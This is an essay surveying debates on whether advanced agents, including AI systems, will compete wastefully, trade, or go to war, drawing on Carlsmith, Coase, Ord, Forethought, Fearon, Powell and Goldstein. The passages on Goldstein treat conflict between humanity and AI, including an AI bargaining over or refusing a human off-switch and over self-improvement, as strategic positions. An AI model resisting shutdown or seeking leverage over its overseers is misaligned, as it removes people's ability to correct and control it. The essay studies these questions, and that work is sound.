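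But a power that lagged by 1 per cent would still have a bubble of 500 light years, enough for a few billion people to live in luxury. For an agent with linear preferences, that would be close to total defeat, so it would have to postpone almost all enjoyment until the race was over and match every wasteful step its rival took. Patience can save a large share of the stars for better uses, but only an agreement to slow down could save the resources both sides burn during the race.

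### Values that spend everything on growth

An agreement is possible only if both sides would rather keep some of the resources than burn them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, thinks discussions of competition often mix up two problems. In the first, everyone loses by competing, as in an arms race, and everyone would welcome a deal. In the second, agents with good values are at a disadvantage because of those values, and their rivals don't want to stop competing.

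He sets the second problem against the "strategy-stealing assumption", which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds roughly that agents with good values can copy whatever their competitors do. Someone who wants the universe full of happiness and someone who wants it full of paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally built. They could also agree not to waste galaxies, since neither wants that.

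The assumption does not hold for what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. He imagines a locust that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy would hate to burn it, and could not offer the locust a deal, because the locust sees the burning as a benefit. Locusts would also enjoy building weapons, so they would have no interest in ending an arms race.

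Carlsmith lists other ways decent agents could fall behind. They may refuse to lie or steal. They may have frail humans to protect, or spend effort on making sure their successors share their values. The most competitive strategy might involve causing suffering, which they will not do. They may also move more slowly than agents that never stop to ask whether they are doing wrong.

Competition might make locusts more likely. *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, by the pseudonymous blogger cousin_it (2026), describes a world of AI-run "blobs" that trade with each other, fight over territory and use up resources in order to grow. A few might have humans in charge, but competition would make them act like the rest. The post makes a good case that such an economy could work without human customers. However, it asserts without argument that this future is the most likely one, and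 does not consider whether the blobs might agree on borders or defend them without using many resources. Carlsmith sees pressure in the same direction, because an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may have an edge over one that values power only as a means. When an audience member challenged him, he admitted that the argument is a little unfair, since it lets him pick from all possible values the ones that good agents would find hardest to beat.

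Carlsmith also questions whether a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might be conscious. Constant competition might also produce as much variety as an ecosystem does. He still thinks such a world could be very bad, and that the risk is too great to allow unlimited competition.

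The limits Carlsmith has in mind include a ban on creating locust-like agents and perhaps controls on settlement, reproduction and military power. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) similarly argued that controlling evolution may require a single authority. Carlsmith finds these remedies frightening too, because whoever enforced them might become a tyrant or halt all progress. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition.

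One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought he had overstated the danger, because distances in space are so vast that whoever reaches a star first could probably hold it by using a small fraction of its resources for defence. The commenter gave this about an 80 per cent chance of being true, and estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith had said in the talk that he often meets people who are confident about defence in space, and that their confidence surprises him.

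Strong defence would help slow growers keep what they have, but not claim anything new. If burning galaxies made locusts 1 per cent faster, they could take nearly all the unclaimed stars without attacking anyone. The 20 per cent estimate therefore also assumes that agents with other aims can keep pace with the locusts while giving up little. That might be true if probes already travel so close to the speed of light that extra fuel adds almost no speed.

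The same commenter noted that defence might fail because the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack. The commenter also gave a chance of about 40 per cent that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a different state that spread outwards and destroyed everything it reached. If so, an agent with few resources could threaten all the others, however well they defended their borders.

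## The view that agents will trade and settle their differences

People who expect agents to trade and settle their differences accept that the agents' goals will stay opposed, and their argument doesn't depend on abundance making anyone easier to satisfy. They expect capable agents to look for an arrangement that each side prefers to a fight, and usually to find one, because most opponents lose something by fighting and could share what they save by avoiding it. Carlsmith's locusts are an exception, since they enjoy the burning itself and no bargain could tempt them. The best-known version of the argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who was writing about smoke, straying cattle and other ways in which one business harms another.

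### Coase's farmer and rancher

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagines a rancher whose cattle wander onto a neighbour's farm and trample the crops. One steer destroys $1 worth of crops a year, a second destroys another $2, and a third another $3. Suppose the rancher has two steers and could earn $2.50 a year from a third, before paying for any damage. (The $2.50 is an invented figure.)

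If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 and earns him $2.50, so he doesn't buy it. If the law lets cattle roam freely, he owes nothing, but the farmer would pay up to $3 to keep the third steer away. The rancher would accept anything above $2.50, so he still doesn't buy it. If the steer earned $3.50, he would buy it under either law. The law determines which of the two ends up richer, but not the number of cattle.

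Economists call this result the Coase theorem. It holds only if someone has first settled who holds which rights, because nobody can buy or sell a right without knowing who owns it. Making a deal must also cost nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". In practice the parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In the example, the farmer and the rancher together gain only 50 cents by agreeing. If the deal cost $1 to arrange, they wouldn't bother, and under the law that lets cattle roam the rancher would keep the third steer. The starting rights would then affect what gets produced as well as who pays.

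Coase described companies and governments as alternatives to bargaining, since a manager or an official can give one order instead of negotiating many contracts. He also noticed that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to get a bigger payment for reducing it. He thought this would not change the herd's size in the long run, but between powerful agents the same tactic could be a dangerous threat.

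### Cheaper deals

Several writers expect AI to lower the cost of making deals so much that Coase's second condition nearly holds. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* for letting AI agents bargain on people's behalf. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, claims that AI is already "collapsing" these costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect AI agents to reduce them dramatically in digital markets, though they note that users will weigh the effort an agent saves them against the quality of its decisions.

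Suppose a factory's smoke does $2 of harm a year to each of 100,000 households, and a filter would cost $50,000 a year. The households would gain $200,000 from the filter, so they ought to buy it. But if organising the deal costs $3 per household, they would spend $300,000 on organising and be worse off. If AI agents could organise it for 5 cents per household, the total cost would be $55,000 and the households would come out $145,000 ahead.

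In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, Ammann divides the work of making and enforcing a deal into four parts: learning the facts, working out what you want, agreeing on terms, and making sure the others comply. An AI advocate could put far more effort into each of these than a human negotiator could, and could pursue many deals at once. Ammann thinks advocates would also need tools such as tamper-evident sensors and secure hardware, so that each side could check the other's claims about the physical world.

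Krier concedes that AI agents would replace some of the old costs with new ones, such as computing power and protecting private data, but he expects a large saving overall. One reader on the Cosmos Institute site, which published his essay, replied that the result would be an arms race and might not be a net gain. The objection is reasonable for haggling, where two tireless negotiators may mostly cancel out each other's efforts. It is weaker for finding partners or checking facts, because both sides gain when those become easier.

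Even free bargaining would not make the results fair. Ammann points out that those who start with more will generally gain more. She suggests that growth might make this tolerable. For example, if Alice has 2 units, Bob has 1, and both double their holdings every year, Bob is always one year behind. But in a finite universe the doubling has to stop, and Bob is then left permanently with half as much as Alice.

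### Compromise between rival moralities

Coase's neighbours both want money, so one can always compensate the other. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, asks whether bargaining also works between groups that disagree about what is good. He imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which will give the winner control of the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists would abolish most wild habitats because of the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

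The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could also keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at 60. Both sides gain because they care most about different things.

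If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, they would expect 80 from the race and the welfarists 20. Tomasik assumes that a deal worth W to the welfarists can be worth up to 100 − W²/100 to the ecologists. Nash's rule then picks the deal with the largest product of gains,

(W − 20) × (20 − W²/100),

which gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Both do better than by racing, but the stronger side still gets most of what it wants. Tomasik accepts that compromises of this kind rest on "might makes right" and sees no way round it.

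The philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) gives examples that people could try today. In one, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to donate 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul gives up meat. Neither would have made the change for its own sake, but each thinks the other's change is well worth making their own.

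Moral trade can work even between direct opponents. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two donations would cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can still make sense if they disagree somewhat about how effective each side's campaigners are. If each thinks their own side's are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. They should still agree to the swap if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

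Such deals need more trust than buying fruit does. Victoria must believe that Paul is avoiding meat when she isn't there, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Receipts or money held in escrow can help with the first worry, but a contract can't prove what someone would have done without it. Ord thinks this problem is smallest for short agreements between people who know each other.

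Moral trade is rare outside politics. Legislators swap support for each other's bills, and in 2000 American voters in different states used websites to swap votes for Al Gore and Ralph Nader. In 2012, a site called Repledge set out to match opposing political donations and send the money to charity instead, but it went offline before making any matches. Ord suspects legal problems. Some people also refuse such trades on principle. Tomasik cites research in which offers of money made people less willing to compromise on sacred values, though they were more open to compromise when the other side offered to concede something it held sacred.

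### Dividing the galaxies

A far richer world would offer much larger trades. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research institute Forethought, describes a case in which most people have common-sense values and would be almost perfectly satisfied with a good life for everyone in the Milky Way. A much smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing in the universe. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies we can reach, both groups get nearly everything they want.

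Moorhouse and MacAskill list several differences that would allow trade even between technologically mature societies. Some groups may want habitable planets to live on, and others may want to preserve especially beautiful parts of space. Some may care about our solar system, while others are happy with a distant galaxy. Impatient groups could trade later resources for earlier ones. Groups may also differ in how much risk they will take, for instance on a galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

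Moorhouse gives an example of a deal over risk in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Annie and Bob will each receive 100 units if the economy expands into space and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie has linear preferences and Bob has logarithmic ones. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the expansion happens and that she will pay him 8 if it doesn't.

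| | If the economy expands | If it doesn't | Certain amount that would be equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Annie has in effect sold Bob insurance. He gives up some resources on average in return for more safety, and she expects to gain resources.

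Two groups can also share the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "hybrid good" for something that serves two value systems at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Each group might prefer this to having half the resources to itself.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to make such deals much easier. Superintelligent delegates would have plenty of time to search for trades that help everyone, and perhaps the means to write contracts that nobody can break. They also warn that the same bargaining power could be used for extortion, and that even a few threats, if carried out, might destroy much of the future's value.

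Distance would remain an obstacle for a civilisation spread over many galaxies. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is 110 million light years across. Delegates sent from its edge as digital signals would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and the congress's decisions would take as long to get back. Tomasik therefore thinks the factions should divide the universe before the first probes leave. They could assign regions, or they could agree on a compromise and send identical probes everywhere to carry it out, so that no faction could gain by settling more than its share. But he doubts that the probes' descendants would keep the same goals for billions of years.

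### Why linear preferences leave less to trade

The division of the galaxies works so well because the majority is easy to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains are unlikely if both sides have linear preferences and care as much about the far future as about the present. Suppose two such groups each own half of every kind of resource. Even if everything were used the way one group wants, that group would get only twice what it can achieve alone, so no deal can more than double what either gets.

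Most deals would bring much less. Suppose each group owns one galaxy, and a hybrid society is 60 per cent as good by each group's standards as the society it would have built for itself. If they build the hybrid in both galaxies, each group gets the equivalent of 1.2 galaxies used its own way, instead of 1. If the hybrid is only 40 per cent as good, each gets 0.8, and would do better building its own society in its own galaxy. When each group's ideal use of matter is very specific, even 40 per cent may be hard to reach.

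Similar views can make trade harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both want the universe filled with worship, but of different gods. Neither can offer the other much, since nobody can worship both gods at once. Either might have more to trade with an environmentalist.

Tomasik similarly notes that if one agent wants only paperclips and another only staples, and both have linear preferences, they are indifferent between dividing the resources and gambling for all of them. They gain from dividing the resources only if this avoids the losses from a fight, or if one agent needs iron while the other needs energy. He also mentions agents that would rather gamble, though he thinks they are rare. If an agent thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much to it as all the matter, so it would prefer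 a 50% chance of getting everything.

Trade could make linear preferences more important over time. Annie's deal with Bob left her with more on average and him with less. If many people like Bob buy safety from people like Annie, most resources may eventually belong to agents with linear preferences, who have the least to gain from trading with one another.

### A deal before anyone knows the winner

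Two great powers could insure each other in a similar way. In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will fall back to 1. Both have logarithmic preferences, and he measures the value of r units as log₁₀(r), so that winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. If a power's chance of winning is p, the race is worth 4p to it on average, the same as a guaranteed

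10⁴ᵖ units.

At even odds this is 10², or 100 units. An equal split would give each power 5,000, fifty times as much. Both would prefer even a 1.1 per cent share to the race.

A power still does better with the equal split as long as 4p is less than log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7. Both powers therefore prefer it when the American chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, they could still agree on an unequal split.

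| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 98% of the total |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

Once the winner is certain, the two powers have nothing left to bargain about, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. Waiting shrinks the surplus they can divide, even if the news could favour either side. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year both powers will learn that one of them has a 90 per cent chance. They could divide a surplus of 9,800 units today, but only about 6,016 next year, whichever of them is ahead. Moorhouse proves that the expected surplus falls with time from any starting odds. The leading power may still want to wait for better terms, but he argues that the weaker one can offer it a large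 enough share to make an early deal worthwhile for both.

These results rely heavily on logarithmic preferences. With even odds, a power with linear preferences would value the race at 5,000.5 units, so it would turn down the 5,000 unless the race itself caused losses. The example also assumes both powers agree on the odds. No court could hold the eventual winner to its promise, though Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that AI could help the powers enforce a deal.

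Agents can also trade over uncertain moral questions. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that resources will turn out to do a hundred times as much moral good as usual. Ben is indifferent to the question. Each will own 50 units either way. Ben promises Ava all of his units if the moral stakes prove high, in return for 6 of hers if they don't. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, while her expected moral impact almost doubles, from 545 to about 1,040. Agents with linear preferences, like these two, can therefore gain a good deal from trading if they care about different possible worlds. They would have to agree in advance on how to settle the question, perhaps by letting an AI model judge it.

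The main objection to early deals is that people would sign away vast resources before they understood them. Someone who can't imagine what to do with a galaxy might sell it for a few comfortable years and later realise what they had given up. Moorhouse points to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of stock markets and were struggling with high inflation, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich.

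Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. The law could require people to show that they understand a deal, or limit how much of their future resources they can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent. A wiser court, or a future AI model that both sides had agreed on, could cancel a deal that was plainly foolish when they made it. States could agree to review their treaty after a set time, as the signatories of the Antarctic Treaty did in 1959. But a review date gives each side a reason to build up its power beforehand, and a deal that is easier to cancel is less useful as insurance. Moorhouse would allow some early deals with safeguards, and he thinks deals to share power between states are the most promising but the hardest to achieve.

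### Goods that everyone values a little

Two agents with linear preferences can at most double what they get, but a million of them might gain far more. Suppose a million people each own one unit of resources. A unit is worth 1 to its owner if she spends it on a private project, such as running simulated copies of herself. If she spends it on something everyone values, such as a new civilisation of happy people, it is worth 0.001 to each of the million.

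A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from February 2026, argues that mostly selfish people might still agree to spend almost everything on shared moral goals. In its example, each of a million people can give up something worth 1 to them, and each gift is worth 0.001 to every person in the group. Nobody will give alone, because they would lose 1 to gain 0.001. If all of them give, each receives a million times 0.001, or 1,000. Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962, writing that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty provided that everyone else did.

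The article also gives a more detailed model, in which ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. A person who spends x dollars on ordinary comforts and y dollars on private projects, while everyone together spends g dollars on the shared good, has a satisfaction of

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

| Who decides | Spent on comforts | Spent on private projects | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
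| One dictator who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on private projects adds 0.025 in value, while a dollar that only one person spends on the shared good adds almost nothing. But if all ten billion people spend a dollar on the shared good, each of them gains 0.05. Forethought concludes that shared goods do best when many people hold power and can coordinate.

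Coordination is difficult because everyone would rather let the others pay. In the example with a million people, someone who keeps her unit while the rest give theirs gets 1,000.999, slightly more than if she had given too. The households near the smoky factory face the same temptation, even if contracts become cheaper. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts work, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they could honestly refuse to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax everyone for goods they vote for, which goes beyond the voluntary trade that Coase and Ord describe.

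Forethought discusses one way agents might give money without being compelled. Some philosophers think an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. An agent that reasons this way would expect the others to keep their money if it keeps its own, so it has a reason to give. But this argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on there being many such minds.

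The gains would also disappear if people shared no goals, or if they always gave a fixed fraction of their income to moral causes, however much good it did. People's giving today is rather like this, since they seldom give much more after learning that a charity is unusually effective.

People also might not choose the goal that most of the world shares. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a dollar spent on her own nation a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on something everyone values. She would rather pool money with a billion fellow nationalists than with all ten billion people, because the smaller group has a tenth as many contributors but funds something she values a hundred times as much. A large group might also agree on something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly. Forethought doubts that such cases would outweigh the benefits, since most people's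 values are not directly opposed. But in those cases, it would have been better if everyone had kept their money.

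## The view that capable agents can still fail to agree

Many governments have started wars after careful thought, and anyone who expects agents to trade instead of fighting has to explain why. Some political scientists try to explain these wars without assuming that leaders are foolish or bloodthirsty. Their explanations matter for advanced AI because they would apply even to agents that make no mistakes in reasoning.

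### Why a deal should exist

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the puzzle with a simple model. Suppose A and B want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both.

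In general, if A wins with probability p and war brings losses of a to A and b to B, the bargaining range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is the sum of these losses, so more destructive weapons make it wider.

Fearon uses this model to reject some popular explanations of war, such as the claim that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. Suppose A holds 0.4 of the prize today and expects a war to be worth 0.5. A would gain from fighting, but it would gain more if B gave it a share of 0.55, and B would keep 0.45 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war. The lack of a world government to prevent war doesn't fully explain it either. A good explanation has to show what stops the two sides from finding such a deal or keeping to it.

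The model assumes that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake, which rules out Carlsmith's locusts. Fearon considers three reasons why other agents might fail to reach a deal: they hide what they know, they can't trust each other to keep a promise, or the prize can't be divided.

### Hidden information and bluffing

The bargaining range can vanish if both sides are optimistic. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will want more than 0.7 of the prize and B more than 0.6. Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree like this only if each knows something the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants a good deal, which gives it a motive to bluff.

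In an invented example, A can make one final demand. It knows that B would lose either 0.1 or 0.3 by fighting a war, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the loss would be 0.3. A tough B, which would lose only 0.1, will accept any demand up to 0.7, and a vulnerable B will accept any demand up to 0.9. If A demands 0.7, it is certain to get it. If it demands 0.9, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting 0.9 and a 40 per cent chance of a war worth 0.5 to it, for an average of 0.74. A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war, even though neither side has miscalculated.

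A tough B could announce that it is tough, but a vulnerable B would say the same thing to get better terms, so A learns nothing. B can be more convincing by doing something that a vulnerable B wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its army. But such a signal often works because it creates a risk of war.

Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914, when Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted the warnings. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how good its own army was. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and revealing how it planned to win would have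 made a Japanese victory less likely.

The same problem affects ordinary trade. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an object is worth to them. A seller who would take $40 has a reason to hold out for $60, and a buyer who would pay $50 has a reason to offer $35, so they may miss a sale that would benefit both. They proved that no bargaining procedure can prevent all such failures when neither side can be sure beforehand that there is a gain to share, both are free to walk away, and no outsider adds money. This would hold even if negotiation cost nothing, so it limits the hopes for Coasean bargaining through AI.

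The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this assumption and found that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible. In a version for the research network CEPR, they give strong enough risk aversion as one condition that allows it. Agents with linear preferences would therefore have more trouble trading efficiently than agents with diminishing returns. Trade also approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, according to several earlier proofs listed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*. The theorem is therefore a greater worry for two superpowers than for a market with a million AI traders.

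The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that hidden information would be an especially serious problem between people and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Developers measure such systems with benchmarks, but nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There would also be no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and even the developers can't see exactly how a trained system reaches its decisions.

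Goldstein argues that people and AI systems could disagree because they may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. Uncertainty alone does not cause disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure. He also expects many people to assume that AI will always be docile, so they may think victory is certain and see no reason to negotiate.

### When power is about to shift

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition under which this happens.

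Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining prizes, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. B would have a 0.4 chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 0.1 chance from the second period on, perhaps because A is building a much better weapon.

If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9. If it waits, A can fight for the nine remaining prizes in the second period and expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8.0. Whatever A promises today, it will not accept less than 8.0 then, which leaves at most 1.0 for B. Even if A also gives B the whole first prize, B gets only 2.0 by waiting, so it attacks now.

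A expects 5.9 from the war and B expects 3.9, so both would have been better off with a lasting split of 6 and 4. A would agree to that split today, but B knows that A would have a reason to break the agreement in the second period.

How far B's chances fall makes all the difference:

| B's chance of winning from the second period | Most that peace can bring B | What B expects from fighting now |
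|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.20 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.30 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.35 | 4.25 | 3.9 |

Peace becomes possible once B can expect to keep a chance of about 0.31. A rising power may therefore want to limit its own strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European custom of "compensation", under which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

The speed of B's decline also matters. Suppose B's chance still falls from 0.4 to 0.1, but in equal steps over the ten periods. A can then avoid a fight by giving B 0.7 of the first prize, 0.63 of the second, and a little less each time after that. These shares add up to 3.9, so B has nothing to gain by fighting. A never has to promise more than it will later be willing to give, because B is still strong enough to insist on the next share.

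Fearon stresses that a declining power like B fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed such a promise.

The article *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that hidden information and commitment problems both create a significant risk of war before one state succeeds, and it gives more weight to the latter. A state that expects its rival to build superintelligence first is in B's position and may have only a short time to act.

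Goldstein expects the same problem between humanity and AI. AI systems tend to improve as developers add data and computing power, and some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. Systems that improve themselves could become stronger even faster. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous because a party that gains power overnight can't keep the peace by making concessions in instalments, as it could if its power grew gradually.

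A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Suppose A would win the single prize with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B did. A now needs more than 0.65 of the prize to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and B needs more than 0.45, which together exceed the whole prize. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve.

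Sometimes the concession itself would change the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to demand more, and a costly war followed. Goldstein expects similar disputes between people and AI systems over whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep a switch to turn it off. An AI that accepts the switch will be weaker in every later negotiation, and so will humans who let an AI improve itself.

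Even a stable balance can be too expensive to maintain. Powell describes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. If the cost became too high, he wrote, the United States might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. A state in this position might prefer one terrible war to paying for weapons forever, though both sides would do better if they could trust each other to disarm.

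### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes seem impossible to share. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne, and the dispute over who it would be led to the Franco-Prussian War. If a prize must go entirely to A or entirely to B, both possible settlements may lie outside the bargaining range. In the single-prize example, B expects 0.3 from war, so it would rather fight than get nothing, and so would A.

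Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because the sides can usually compensate each other. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The sides could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Two kings could in theory have alternated year by year, though domestic politics would have made that unworkable.

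Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. A and B could hold a lottery that gave A a 0.6 chance of the prize and B a 0.4 chance. The lottery would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war, because they would take the same gamble without the losses from fighting. A lottery would also suit agents that like risk, such as Tomasik's agent that would rather gamble for all the matter in the universe than take half.

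Whichever agent loses the lottery has a reason to ignore the result. If A loses, it gets nothing by accepting the loss but can expect 0.5 from a war, and B in the same position can expect 0.3. The lottery is therefore useful only if something makes the loser respect the result.

A dispute over an off-switch would be hard to settle with such a lottery. Payments might make the loss easier to bear, but the loser would also have to give up some of the power it needed to enforce them.

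### Different ideas of a fair deal

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, thinks disagreement over which deal is fair could be enough to cause disaster. Its paper *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes AI systems that follow different but reasonable rules for deciding which offers to accept.

Suppose A and B again have 1 unit to divide and would get 0.3 and 0.1 without a deal. If A's developers built it to insist on Nash's solution and B's developers built it to insist on an even split, A will demand 0.6 and B will demand 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so the talks fail and the agents waste more than half of the unit. Both rules are defensible, and each agent might have done well against a copy of itself.

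B has a reason to commit in advance to rejecting unfair offers, even if that means refusing 0.4 and getting 0.1, because an agent known to accept anything above 0.1 will be offered little more than that. The Center suggests that an AI system might pick up such a commitment by competing with other agents during training or by imitating people.

People's ideas of fairness vary between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The Center cites research in which average offers by Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. There is also some evidence that people cooperate less with partners from other cultures, but the Center considers it weak because distrust of strangers could explain it equally well.

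AI systems may also begin with different assumptions about one another. One system might make a threat it considers credible, while the other takes it for a bluff. Such differences can arise by chance during training, and the Center thinks they could persist because the same behaviour often fits several theories about what a rival will do.

Very capable systems might try to agree on a rule for bargaining before they bargain. But any rule will favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. The Center calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". It thinks human developers may find agreement easier because they can't yet tell which rule will benefit them. Moorhouse's argument for insuring against an AI race also depends on nobody yet knowing who will win.

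Shared expectations also help limit wars after they start. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies often hold back at obvious dividing lines, such as a river or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

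Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would share few dividing lines. AI systems might have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for them sparing ours, and the data centres they run on might stand inside human cities. He suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. This might help, but it would also give the AI systems a secure base, which could make the shift in power worse.

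### Why aligned systems can still fight

AI systems could come into conflict even if each did exactly what its owner wanted and no owner wanted a war. The Center illustrates this with the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and they came close to one anyway. Each wanted peace on its own terms and had reasons to hold out for them, so the crisis did not require a failure to serve human values. AI systems that served these governments faithfully would have held out for the same terms.

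An AI system that is trying to help its owner could also get into conflicts the owner would reject. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) lists two possible causes: the system may lack the skills needed for cooperation, or it may misunderstand what its owner would want when dealing with others. The system could consult its owner first, but the Center also asks when that would fail to prevent a catastrophic decision.

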